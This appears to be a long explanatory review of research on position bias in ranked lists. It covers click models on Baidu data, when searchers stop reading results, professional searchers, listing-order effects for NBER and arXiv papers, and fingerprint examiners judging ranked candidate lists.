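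The finding about purchases is less secure than the one about searches. The experiment randomized where hotels appeared, but people chose which ones to look into. Someone who opens the page of a low-ranked hotel may have seen something especially attractive in its listing, and would then be more likely to book it. This could hide a tendency to favour top-ranked hotels. People can also judge hotels by the prices and photographs on their pages, so rank could matter more when the evidence is harder to assess.

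### A billion searches on Baidu

The largest public test of these corrections uses data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its researchers released a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and expert relevance judgements for 7,008 queries. In their tests, four methods of correcting for position bias did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found serious problems with those tests. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than every model in the original comparison. One method used position-bias values copied from a software library instead of values estimated from Baidu's data. More than a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as entries with only a dash for a title.

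Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and repeated the tests on a sample of about 2.4 million sessions. They estimated position bias with three versions of intervention harvesting and with EM. All four gave broadly similar curves, with a strong advantage for the top ranks. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't validate the position-based model, because every method assumed it. The researchers also had no deliberate swaps to check the curves against, and the documents that changed rank may not have done so at random.

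Correcting for position bias reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently produce rankings that experts judged better. The choice of training objective and document features made a much larger difference. When Hager and colleagues applied the corrections while training language models to rank documents, some helped and others made the rankings worse.

A model can predict clicks well by learning that people favour the top, even if it estimates the quality of the results poorly. Or the corrections may have improved the rankings for Baidu's users, but the experts wanted something different. Only about 13% of the queries the experts judged appeared in the training sample, so the models mostly had to generalize to new queries.

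A ranking system's success in later competitions with the Baidu data is weak evidence that its estimate of attention is right. The winning team in one 2023 contest corrected for position bias, but the contestants did not compare their models with uncorrected versions. In another contest, the organizers found that one correction clearly beat an uncorrected model that scored each document separately, but barely beat one that learned from whole lists. Thumbtack could test its rankings more directly by showing them to customers and checking whether more customers found someone to hire.

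## When do people stop reading down a list?

People tend to stop reading a list when the results so far suggest that the rest won't be worth their time. They stay longer when the top results are good, and some leave after a few poor ones, before they reach anything useful. Predicting where a particular person will stop is much harder. Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues (2015), in *Searching and Stopping*, compared six stopping rules against real searches, and even the best was hardly more accurate than guessing the average stopping depth every time.

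### When another list would be better

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, applied ideas about how animals look for food to people looking for information. An animal feeding on a bush finds berries more and more slowly as it strips the branches, and eventually it would do better to walk to another bush. According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), the animal gets the most food over time if it leaves when its rate of feeding drops to the average rate for the whole area, including the time spent walking. By the same reasoning, a searcher would do best to leave a results page and write a new query when the rate of finding useful information on that page drops to the average for the whole search, including the time spent writing queries.

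Suppose every list a person can call up has five items, worth 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units of value in that order. Each item takes a minute to read. The table shows the average value per minute when starting a new list takes two minutes and when it takes six.

| Items read from each list | Total value | Value per minute, new list takes 2 minutes | Value per minute, new list takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
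| 1 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.260 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.229 | 0.145 |

If getting a new list takes two minutes, the reader should stop after three items, which yield 1.3 units in five minutes, or 0.26 a minute. The fourth item would take another minute and add only 0.2 units, so the reader does better by moving on. If getting a new list takes six minutes, the best average falls to 0.15 units a minute, and the fourth item is worth reading but the fifth is not.

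People should therefore read further down a list when a new one is hard to get and when the current one is better than most. Azzopardi, Kelly and Brennan tested the first prediction in 2013. In *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior* (2014), Wu, Kelly and Sud report that people who had to use a slower query form typed fewer queries and went further down each list.

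Biologists have tested this kind of theory much more often on animals. In *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) reviewed the early evidence and concluded that the simple models fitted it reasonably well but would need a lot of modification.

### Judging a page by its snippets

Searchers judge each unopened result by its "information scent", the cues in the snippet that suggest how useful the page will be. Wu and colleagues suggested that people also use the first page of results as a sample of everything the query found.

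They tested this on 48 university staff but lost one person's data to a logging failure. Each person worked on six open-ended tasks, such as researching methods of tattoo removal, and saved useful pages until satisfied. Participants wrote their own queries, but the first three in each task returned lists the researchers had prepared. In three tasks, the first page had one, three or five good results, starting from rank 1. In the other three, it had four good results, in different places. The poor results were obviously off topic (tattoo designs instead of tattoo removal, for example), and no one said they suspected anything.

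| Ranks of the good results | Left without opening any result | Average number opened | Average deepest rank opened | Next typed a new query | Next ended the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 78% | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 12.8% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 72% | 10% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6% | 2.8 | 6.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 to 4 | 11.9% | 2.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 25% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 8 | 10.2% | 2.4 | 6.3 | 53% | 23% |
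| 4 to 7 | 20.2% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 66% | 14% |

When only the first result was good, people left without opening it 42% of the time. They ended the task after only 1% of these queries, so they weren't leaving because they had already found enough. They seem to have judged the page as a whole and decided that their query had failed, since a reader who considered each result separately from the top would have opened the first. One participant said the results were a sign of needing to "re-strategize".

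The position of the good results also mattered. People abandoned 20% of pages whose four good results began at rank 4, compared with 12% when the four began at rank 1. They abandoned the pages with the later start more often than pages with only three good results at the top. Still, in about 80% of cases, people did not abandon a page that began with three poor results.

The figures for click depth probably exaggerate how much further people read on better pages. If the results are good down to rank 5, people have more reason to click on the lower ones, even if they would have read that far anyway. Among searches that stayed on the first page, Wu and colleagues found that the lowest rank the cursor reached averaged 3.4 on pages with one good result and 4.7 on pages with five. The cursor is an imperfect guide to where people look, but this difference is much smaller than the difference in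 click depth.

Participants went to the second page for about a fifth of queries, regardless of how good the first page was. Some said they were used to Google putting anything relevant on the first page, or found it easier to start a new search. Others saw the next page as just another click. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort turned to later pages less often (a correlation of −0.33), so looking at more pages doesn't necessarily mean someone is thinking harder.

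### The same pages on a phone

In *Using Information Scent to Understand Mobile and Desktop Web Search Behavior*, Ong, Järvelin and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 72 students, half on laptops and half on phones. They fixed only the first page of results for the first query in each task. Students could save a result without opening it by ticking a box beside its snippet, so abandonment here means neither opening nor saving any result.

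As the number of good results rose from one to five, abandonment fell from 39% to 17% on laptops and from 28% to 11% on phones. The researchers found neither change statistically significant, but each of their tests covered only one device and a few dozen searches. The percentages imply that, across both devices, students abandoned about 24 of 72 pages with one good result and 10 of 71 with five. A simple comparison of those totals gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is rough because the same students saw both kinds of page. Still, the results look more like weak support for Wu and colleagues than a failure to replicate their findings.

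Moving four good results from the top of the page to ranks 4 to 7 roughly doubled abandonment on both devices, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The phones showed only three results at a time, so phone users at first saw nothing useful on the pages with the good results lower down. They still found something to open or save on 81% of those pages.

Typing is harder on a phone, so the marginal value theorem would predict that phone users type fewer queries and read further down each list of results. They did type fewer queries, 1.9 per task compared with 2.7 on laptops. But they didn't scroll as far after the first query. The lowest result to appear on screen had an average rank of 11.8 on phones and 14.2 on laptops. Scrolling past a result also takes more effort on a small screen, so this is not a clean test of the theorem.

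*Patterns of Search Result Examination*, an eye-tracking study by Abualsaud and Smucker, found that when people typed a new query instead of clicking, the best explanation was that none of the results they had looked at was relevant. A good result further down the list doesn't prevent this if they never see it.

### Enough from this list or enough for the task

If people satisfice, or settle for something good enough, they should stop sooner when good results are plentiful. Foraging theory seems to predict the opposite, that people will stay longer on a list that is better than the alternatives. The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports both predictions. With five good results instead of one, people opened more of the results, but they were also much more likely to end the task afterwards.

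The two ideas are compatible if people decide separately when to leave a list and when to end a search. They can leave a poor list because another might be better, and end the search because they have what they need. Several participants had a number of good pages in mind, some three or four and some five or six. Others stopped when they had heard both sides of a question, felt able to discuss it, or had lost interest.

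Pirolli and Card also saw no conflict. Pixelcharmer's *Cognitive Models for Web Design* quotes them as saying that satisficing often amounts to making the best local choice with limited resources and imperfect information.

Someone who will settle for one good result behaves like the reader in the cascade model. Someone who needs several has to keep count and may misjudge how much is left to find. Wu and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people who stopped searching overestimated how much of the relevant material they had found.

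### Simpler rules for giving up

The simplest model of stopping gives the reader a fixed chance of going on to the next result, usually written φ. This is the model behind rank-biased precision, a measure that Moffat and Zobel proposed for scoring search engines. The share of readers who reach rank k is

φ^(k − 1)

If φ is 0.7, 49% of readers reach the third result and 4% reach the tenth. The model is easy to use but, like the position-based model, does not account for what the reader has already found.

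Economic models take account of what the reader has found and the effort needed to continue. Azzopardi proposed in 2011 that a searcher should stop when the gain from one more result equals the value of the effort it takes. If a minute's effort is valued at what the reader could have gained from other lists in that time, this rule gives the same answer as the marginal value theorem.

Other rules count only poor results. Under Cooper's "frustration point" rule of 1973, a reader stops after seeing a certain number of them. Kraft and Lee later called a similar rule the "disgust" rule and combined it with a satisficing rule, so that the reader stops on reaching either limit.

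Where a reader stops depends on whether they count all poor results or only consecutive ones. Maxwell and colleagues give the example of a list where only the first and fourth of seven results are good. A reader who quits after three poor results in total stops at rank 5, but one who quits after three in a row continues to rank 7.

### Six rules and 48 searchers

Maxwell and colleagues tested their six rules on search records from 48 undergraduates, who each spent 20 minutes on each of two topics, trying to find as many relevant documents as they could. The researchers did not test satisficing, because the students had no reason to settle for a few documents. For each query, they worked out where each rule would have stopped and compared that rank with those of the last result the student opened and the last one under the cursor. The table shows the average squared difference, so lower figures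 mean a closer match.

| When the reader stops | Error for last result opened | Error for last result under the cursor |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed rank | 250 | 308 |
| After a total number of poor results | 244 | 298 |
| After a number of poor results in a row | 253 | 302 |
| When a snippet repeats too many words from earlier ones | 279 | 351 |
| When a snippet's overall wording is too close to earlier ones | 301 | 390 |
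| When the gain per second is too low | 277 | 359 |

The most accurate rule was to stop after nine poor results in total. Stopping at rank 13, regardless of the quality of the results, was almost as accurate.

All six rules predicted individual searches badly. The last result the students opened had an average rank of 9.6, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so guessing the average every time would give a mean squared error of about 250 (15.8²). The best rule reduced that by only about 2%, even though the researchers had chosen its limit to fit these same students. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rank matches the average depth but not the variation around it.

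The foraging rule did worse than a fixed rank, but the tested version differs from the marginal value theorem. It compared a threshold with the average gain from the list so far, counting the time spent on the query, while the theorem compares the next item with the average gain available elsewhere. In the invented example with two-minute queries, a reader should stop after three items. Under the tested rule, with a threshold of 0.26 and a minimum of two items, the reader would stop after two because the average is then only 0.25. The researchers also used one threshold for everyone, although students with better queries had more to gain by moving on.

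The students might have found more by following a simple rule for when to stop. Maxwell and colleagues estimated that, with the same queries, stopping at rank 13 each time would have raised the students' average score for relevant documents from 12.6 to 15.0, and stopping after nine poor results would have raised it to 15.8. These estimates come from a simulation that used average reading times, so they don't account for tiredness or differences between readers.

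### A better result for foraging on Bing

Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, tested a more flexible version of foraging theory. In their model, the chance of continuing depends on whether the reader has found enough and whether the page is yielding value fast enough. If G is the value found so far and t is the time spent, the chance is C₁ × C₂, where

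C₁ = 1 − 1/(1 + b × e^(R(T − G)))

C₂ = 1/(1 + b × e^(R(A − G/t)))

T is the amount the reader wants, and A is the lowest rate of gain they will accept. R sets how strictly the reader follows these limits, and b adjusts their general willingness to continue. Azzopardi and colleagues set T to 0.2, A to 0.1, R to 10 and b to 0.25 to represent a casual web searcher.

With these settings, a reader has a 39% chance of continuing after a worthless first result and a less than 0.01% chance after an excellent one worth 1 unit. In the persistence model, the best value of φ for the same data was 0.1, so 10% of readers would continue in either case.

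The researchers used 673,376 desktop Bing searches for 1,000 popular queries, with paid judges rating the results. They also estimated how long people spent on different kinds of result. In the main column, a panel of facts about a person or company took about nine times as long as an ordinary link, so assuming that every item takes the same time would badly misstate the rate of gain.

Azzopardi and colleagues report that the foraging model matched people's last click, time spent and value gained better than common alternatives did. But for most of the queries, people were trying to reach a particular website, and almost any model in which they can stop once they find it should do well. The students in the other test, by contrast, wanted to find as many documents as they could. The last click also doesn't show whether people read and rejected more results afterwards.

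Together, the tests suggest that a good model of when people stop has to take account of what they have already found. The tests don't establish that people compare rates of gain as the marginal value theorem describes.

### When the first few results mislead

The marginal value theorem assumes that readers know what the next item will yield. In practice they have to infer it from the results they have already seen, so quitting after a few poor results can be sensible.

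Suppose half of a person's queries produce strong lists, where each result has a 50% chance of being good, and half produce weak lists, where the chance is 10%. Before looking, the person should estimate a 30% chance that the first result is good. The table shows how that estimate should change as the person reads the results.

| Results seen so far | Chance that the list is strong | Chance that the next result is good |
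|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| One poor | 36% | 24% |
| Two poor | 24% | 19% |
| One good | 83% | 43% |
| One good, then four poor | 32% | 23% |
| One good, then five poor | 21% | 18% |

If the person stops when the chance of another good result drops below 20%, two poor results at the start are enough to make them stop. If the first result is good, it takes five poor ones after it. The same rule could therefore make someone appear much more patient with one list than with another.

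The model that Azzopardi and colleagues tested on Bing doesn't include this kind of learning. In the model, a reader who has found nothing has the same 39% chance of continuing after each result.

Judging a list by its top items works well when the ranking is good, because the items below are usually no better, but it works badly when the ranking puts the best items too low. Suppose the first three items on a list are worthless and the next three are worth 0.9 units each. If starting a list takes two minutes and reading each item takes one, reading all six yields 2.7 units in eight minutes, or about 0.34 per minute. That is well above the 0.26 per minute available elsewhere in the earlier example, but a reader who leaves after two or three items never reaches the valuable ones.

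A web searcher who makes this mistake may find the same material with another query. Someone working through a fixed queue can't do that, and may stop for a different reason, such as the end of a shift.

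## Do professional searchers look further and trust the ranking less?

Some professional searchers report looking through far more results than casual users do, especially when they need to find everything on a subject. In one survey, the typical healthcare information specialist examined 175 results and the typical legal researcher 21. But expert readers still favour the top of a list. When researchers receive a list of new papers in their own field, the first paper gets more readers and more citations, even if it came first by accident.

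### What four professions say they do

In *Information Retrieval in the Workplace*, Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi compare how four professions search. They surveyed 108 legal researchers, 64 recruiters and 107 healthcare information specialists in 2016 and 2017. Most of the legal researchers were practising lawyers. Many of the healthcare specialists were librarians, whose work can include finding all the studies on a medical question for a systematic review. Their data on the fourth group, 81 patent analysts, come from an earlier survey by Joho and colleagues for the Information Retrieval Facility (IRF). The table shows the median answers.

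| Profession | Results examined | Minutes per result | Queries per task | Hours per search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 21 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Recruitment | 30 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Healthcare information | 175 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Patents | 100 | 5 | 15 | 12 |

Participants in Guan and Cutrell's web search experiment looked at an average of only 3.5 to 6.1 results, depending on where the right one was in the list. This measure isn't quite the same as the one for professionals, because Guan and Cutrell counted a glance at a snippet as a look, while professionals who spend three to five minutes on a result have evidently opened it.

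Answers varied widely within each profession. The middle half of the healthcare group, for example, examined between 75 and 500 results. The four professions' averages did not differ significantly in a standard test, but extreme answers probably explain that. Recruiters examined a median of 30 results but an average of 1,912, and a single answer of about 100,000 would account for most of that average and nearly all of the spread around it, so the medians describe the typical person better than the averages do.

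People may also misjudge their own habits. Legal researchers said they examined about 21 results for about five minutes each, or about 105 minutes in total, but estimated that the whole search task took about 20 minutes. Some may have left out reading time, since the survey counted a task as finished once it had produced a set of results to analyse. Russell-Rose and colleagues acknowledge that what people report may not match what they do.

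It is also unclear how far down any one list the respondents went. Legal researchers and recruiters usually write one long query and revise it. If a legal researcher's 21 results come from three versions of a query, the researcher looked at seven per list, hardly more than a casual searcher does. This division doesn't apply to healthcare and patent searches, where people combine many short queries into one and read the combined results.

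Verberne, He and colleagues (2019) also concluded in *Information search in a professional context* that professional search is very different from web search, though they describe their study as relatively small.

### Why professionals like Boolean queries

All four professions rated Boolean logic as the most important feature for writing effective queries. A Boolean query joins search terms with words such as AND, OR and NOT, and each document either matches it or doesn't. One patent analyst used such a query to look for rodent poisons designed to deter people and pets. One line found documents that mentioned rats, mice or other rodents, another found documents that mentioned bait or poison, and a third kept only documents in both sets. Later lines narrowed the results to documents that also mentioned deterring humans or pets, or that named a bitter additive.

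A searcher who gets 5,000 matches can add conditions until the set is small enough to read in full. The order of the documents then matters much less, because the searcher doesn't have to stop partway down. But the narrower query may exclude a relevant document.

Healthcare specialists and patent analysts rated relevance ranking lowest of all the query features, though still above neutral on average. Legal researchers and recruiters rated it higher. Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest that a ranking formula may be too opaque and too hard to reproduce for people who have to account for their searches. A patent attorney who overlooks an earlier patent may expose a client to a lawsuit, and the attorney's colleagues may want to retrace the search. They can rerun a Boolean query and see why each document matched.

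These ratings don't show how the respondents use a ranked list. Respondents rated how important ranking was for formulating effective queries, and some may have given it a low score because ranking happens after they write the query. Someone can also consider ranking unimportant and still read the top results more carefully.

### Researchers using a ranked search engine

Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for arXiv whose users were mostly academics. In its logs, these users rarely clicked the fifth result or lower, so knowing the subject did not lead them to click far down the page.

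However, a log doesn't show what each person needed. Many of the researchers were probably looking for a paper they already knew about, and someone who finds it at rank 1 has no reason to continue. This log also has no comparison group of casual users searching the same collection, so it can't show whether researchers look further than other people.

### The first paper in a weekly email

Lists of new papers provide better evidence when their order has little to do with quality. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied an email that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, sent to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. It listed the week's new working papers, about 20 on average, with the titles at the top and the abstracts below.

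The NBER listed the papers by serial number, which it assigned after staff had checked that each paper met its rules. Authors couldn't predict how long the checks would take, and the employee who compiled the list had never received a request for a better place. Feenberg and colleagues also found no link between a paper's place and signs of its likely quality, such as having a highly cited author. The order was therefore close to random, although nobody had shuffled it.

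Among papers from the same week, the one in first place received 33% more views of its web page, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. An average paper had 921 views and 195 downloads, so first place meant roughly 300 extra views and 60 extra downloads. Views and downloads fell further with each place down the list, except that the last paper got a boost. Citations did not reliably decline after first place.

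In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers report that the effect appeared both among subscribers with ".edu" addresses, whom they treat as experts, and among other subscribers, though it may not have been equally large in both groups. An academic address is only a rough sign of expertise, since students and administrators have them too. Citations are better evidence that position influenced experts, because mostly researchers cite economics papers. In the summary, the researchers put the gain in citations at about 25%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

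Feenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that readers who are short of time skim, looking at the first few papers and perhaps the last. If readers went down the list until they had found enough, the last paper would not get a boost. Trust in the ranking can't explain much of the effect either, unless readers wrongly assumed that the NBER put the best paper first.

About half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, so a paper in fifth place on the full list might have come first on theirs. This probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomize the order of papers in each announcement, which shares the advantage of first place more fairly among authors but doesn't stop readers from favouring the first paper.

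### Physicists who aim for first place

The daily lists of new papers on arXiv are harder to interpret because authors can influence where their papers appear. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied papers from 2002 to 2004, when arXiv listed submissions roughly in the order they arrived. A paper submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline therefore appeared at or near the top of the next day's list. In astrophysics, authors submitted five times as many papers in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. They had reason to want a top position, because the astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers with full abstracts and readers could see only the first two without scrolling.

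Authors may take more trouble to get a top place for their best papers, which would earn more citations anyway. To separate this self-promotion from the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg used the submission times. For astrophysics, they assumed that authors who submitted within ten minutes after the deadline wanted a top place and those who submitted more than half an hour after it didn't care. They left out the papers in between. Of the papers in first place, 510 were submitted within the ten minutes and 147 were there by accident, for example because few authors had hurried to submit that day.

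They also studied two branches of particle physics, theory and the more experimentally oriented phenomenology, using a single 20-minute cut-off. The table shows how much higher the median was for papers in first place than for papers well down the list.

| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by accident | Downloads, all papers in first place | Downloads, papers there by accident |
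|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

Papers listed first by accident still gained readers and citations, which suggests that visibility matters, but Haque and Ginsparg conclude that self-promotion had the stronger effect on citations. In astrophysics, papers whose authors had hurried to submit early had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers whose authors had not.

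The percentages are less precise than they look because the medians are small. In particle theory, papers in first place by accident had a median of 11 citations, compared with 8 for papers lower down. If the median of 11 were one citation higher or lower, the 38% gain would be 50% or 25%.

Accidental places also aren't quite random. The deadline falls in the middle of the night in much of Asia, so papers from there were more likely to land in the middle of the list, and they had fewer citations on average. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) therefore compared accidental first places with middle places separately for each region. Papers by European authors had a median of 12 citations in first place and 8 in the middle in particle theory, and 12 and 6 in phenomenology. For North American authors, the medians were 14 and 8 in phenomenology but 12 and 11 in theory. Time zones are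 unlikely to explain the whole advantage of first place, but its size remains uncertain.

In both branches of particle physics, papers at the end of the list also gained readers and citations, and those in the middle did worst. Just under a fifth of web readers in these fields used a page that listed each day's papers in reverse order, so they saw the last paper first. Other readers may have skimmed the middle and paid attention again near the end. Reverse reading probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the NBER email listed its papers in only one order and the last paper still gained readers.

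A paper held its place for only one day, yet citations still differed years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra early readers produce a few early citations, which then attract more. But more readers don't always lead to more citations. Haque and Ginsparg cite a randomized trial in eleven journals in which making articles free to read increased downloads but not citations a year later.

### Lawyers who overestimated what they had found

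Searchers can read every result and still miss most of the relevant documents. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reported a test of IBM's STAIRS system on about 350,000 pages that lawyers were searching. The searches retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents, but the lawyers believed they had found far more.

The results gave little sign of a problem, because about 75% of the documents retrieved were relevant (Salton, 1986). If a collection contains 100 relevant documents, a search with 20% recall and 75% precision returns about 27 documents, of which 20 are relevant. The lawyer sees mostly useful documents and nothing to indicate that the search missed another 80 relevant ones.

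The lawyers missed those 80 documents because the searches never returned them, so position bias can't explain the failure. STAIRS searched for particular words, and the writer of a relevant document may have used words that didn't occur to the searcher. Blair (1986) explains in *Full text retrieval* that the system could also sort its results, but only in sets of up to 200 documents. Salton considered STAIRS typical of the systems then in use but thought that better weighting of search terms might have improved its performance.

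The recall figure is an estimate, since nobody could read 350,000 pages to check every search. Blair (1996) later defended the method in detail in *STAIRS redux*. The study is also four decades old, and modern search systems can match documents by meaning as well as by exact words, so recall may now be much better. The lawyers' overconfidence is probably a more lasting problem, because searchers still can't see what a query has missed. Russell-Rose and colleagues cite interviews from the same period in which patent attorneys at AT&T Bell Laboratories had trouble knowing when they had tried every approach.

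### Expertise, the task and the tool

How many results professionals examine seems to depend more on the task than on experience. The legal researchers in the survey had spent an average of 13.9 years in their current role and the healthcare specialists 12.0, but the typical healthcare specialist examined about eight times as many results. Healthcare specialists often need every relevant study, while legal researchers can usually stop when they have enough to support an argument. The patent analysts also examined fewer results than the healthcare specialists, perhaps because they sometimes need only one document to show that an invention isn't new. But the professions also use different databases and methods, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the task.

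Some professionals place little value on ranking, probably in large part because of their tools. Most patent and medical databases encourage people to build a set of documents line by line, and a reader who goes through the whole set has little need for a ranking. On the arXiv search engine, which did rank its results, researchers rarely clicked below the top few. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of tool, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

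Expertise probably helps most with writing queries and judging documents. For instance, someone who knows a medical database's official subject terms can find studies that a novice would miss. But in a study that Russell-Rose and colleagues cite, law students who used a legal database for a year became faster and learned more commands but made no fewer errors.

There is little evidence that expertise weakens position bias. The paper listed first in the NBER email got about a third more views, a smaller advantage than the top item had in the shuffled recommendation lists that Collins and colleagues studied. But many readers of those lists were researchers too. NBER subscribers could also scan a whole week's titles at the top of the email, so the layout may explain the difference just as well as expertise.

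## Does rank sway experts who must judge every item?

Rank seems to have little effect on experts' conclusions when they must judge every item on a list. In the most direct test, fingerprint examiners missed 26% of true matches at the top of the list and 29% of those lower down, a gap that could be due to chance. But they spent longer on the top candidate, and their rare false matches were mostly near the top.

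Unlike readers of the weekly economics email, who could skip most of the papers, an expert who must record a conclusion about every item has to look at each one, so the examination probability is 1 at every rank. Rank can then matter only by changing how much scrutiny an item gets or how the expert judges it, which would be a form of trust bias.

### Twenty-three examiners on ordinary casework

A computer can compare a fingerprint from a crime scene, called a latent mark, with millions of stored prints. It returns a candidate list of the most similar prints, best first, with a similarity score for each. A human examiner then compares the latent mark with the candidates and decides whether any came from the same finger.

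Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects these decisions. They put prepared lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court. The examiners did not know they were taking part in a study.

The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality whose true matches they knew. They searched a database of just over 3,000 people's fingerprints to produce lists of 10 candidates for half of the marks and 20 for the rest. They either left the true match out or put it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners got the same mark with its match in different places, so the researchers could compare positions without the mark's difficulty skewing the results.

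The examiners had to label every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after they had found a match. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) is a journal article on the same experiment, so it and the report are one piece of evidence.

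### Missed matches at each position

The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27%). The table combines the two list lengths, and the number of lists in each row is calculated from the report's percentages.

| Place of the true match | Lists | Wrongly called inconclusive | Wrongly excluded | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 12.1% | 14.1% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 304 | 12.2% | 16.1% | 28.3% |
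| Near the bottom | 304 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 26.3% |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and examiners did as well with matches in last place as with those in first. Combining the three lower positions gives a miss rate of 28.6%, 2.4 percentage points higher than at the top. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1.7 to 6.5 points, so a small effect is possible but a very large one is unlikely. In the MSN Search experiment, by contrast, people looking for information often passed over a right answer they had seen at rank 2.

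Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, cite a study by the FBI and the contractor Noblis in which examiners missed 7.5% of matches. The marks in that study were harder than usual, which helps to explain the high rate, but Gibb and Riemen report similar rates in Dutch police work.

Half of the lists also contained a true match, whereas most searches in real casework find nothing, and people may miss more matches when matches are rare. When a list did contain the match, it was in first place about half the time, so rank was still a useful clue and it was reasonable to give the top candidate some extra attention.

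### More time on the top candidate

Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first in the list than when it was anywhere else. The effect of position on time was large (partial eta squared of about 0.47, where 0.14 counts as large). The real gap between first and last place was probably bigger than the measured one, because the last candidate's time included the extra clicks to submit the list.

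Some of the extra time at the top may come from learning the mark rather than from trust in the ranking. An examiner who starts at the top has to study the mark while looking at the first candidate, and can reuse that knowledge for the rest.

Examiners made more errors on quick comparisons, so Dror and Wertheim tested whether position mattered more when the examiner was quick. They used a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a miss from position and comparison time together, and found that it did (p = 0.007). Their estimates imply that examiners working fast enough to miss half of the matches lower in the list would miss about 40% of those at the top.

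The report's claim that position caused misses rests mainly on this result, which is weaker than it looks because the same estimates imply the opposite for slow comparisons. At a speed where examiners would miss 15% of lower matches, they would miss about 21% of those at the top. The two miss rates are equal at about 29%, close to the overall average, which is why position made so little difference overall.

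The researchers also didn't control how long examiners took. An examiner may decide quickly because the match is obvious, or because they have wrongly ruled it out. Since examiners usually spent longer on the top candidate, the few quick decisions about it may have been unusually easy ones. The regression seems to treat the comparisons as independent, although only 23 people made them.

Dror and Wertheim ran another experiment with new prints, varying both position and scores. This time, position had no detectable effect on misses (p = 0.88) or comparison time (p = 0.30), though the test of comparison time appears to have pooled all the examiners, which makes it less sensitive than comparing each examiner's own times. The link between position and speed also reversed, with slower comparisons raising the risk of a miss more for matches lower on the list than for those at the top. The later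 experiment does not support the idea that hurried examiners miss more matches when those matches are lower on the list.

### False matches near the top

A false identification is usually a more serious error than a miss because it can implicate an innocent person. The examiners made 49 false identifications in the first experiment, fewer than one per thousand comparisons, mostly at ranks 1 and 2. The odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10, and by about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

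However, the computer had put the most similar prints first, so a non-matching print at rank 1 was probably more like the mark than one at rank 10, and would have been easier to mistake for a match wherever it appeared in the list.

Dror and Wertheim try to rule out similarity as the cause of false identifications by looking only at lists that contained the true match. In the lists of 20, examiners made four false identifications, each of a print ranked above the true match. The researchers argue that if similarity were responsible, examiners would not have chosen a wrong print when a better one was available. But the examiners judged each candidate separately, and anyone working from the top would have reached the wrong print before seeing the right one. Also, when the researchers moved the true match, they left the other candidates in the computer's order, so the most similar wrong prints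 were still near the top.

Some of the errors may have been misclicks. Examiners knew that a list could contain at most one match, but 37 of the 49 false identifications were on lists where they had marked two or more prints as matches. After discussing this with examiners, the researchers concluded that the likely cause was clicking a button repeatedly or clicking the wrong one. The other 12 false identifications were still concentrated near the top. The 37 include all four errors in lists of 20 that contained the true match, so in those cases the examiner had also identified at least one other print, possibly the correct one.

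Dror and Wertheim point out that slips could be a sign of bias if people are less careful when they expect a match. But four errors on lists with several identifications are poor evidence that examiners preferred a wrong print because it was at the top.

An experiment on scores, again with new prints, provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers shuffled the prints in some lists, so that a print's position no longer depended on its similarity to the mark. Examiners made 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top. In lists of 10, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times as high when the prints were shuffled. If shuffled and unshuffled lists were about equally common, most of the 16 false identifications in lists of 10 came from shuffled lists, where similarity can't explain a cluster at the top. But the researchers didn't test for a cluster in shuffled lists alone,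 and there were very few errors to analyze.

### Rank and the score beside it

In the shuffled lists, each print took on the score of its new position, so the print at the top also had the highest score. An examiner who favoured it could have been responding to its position, its score or both.

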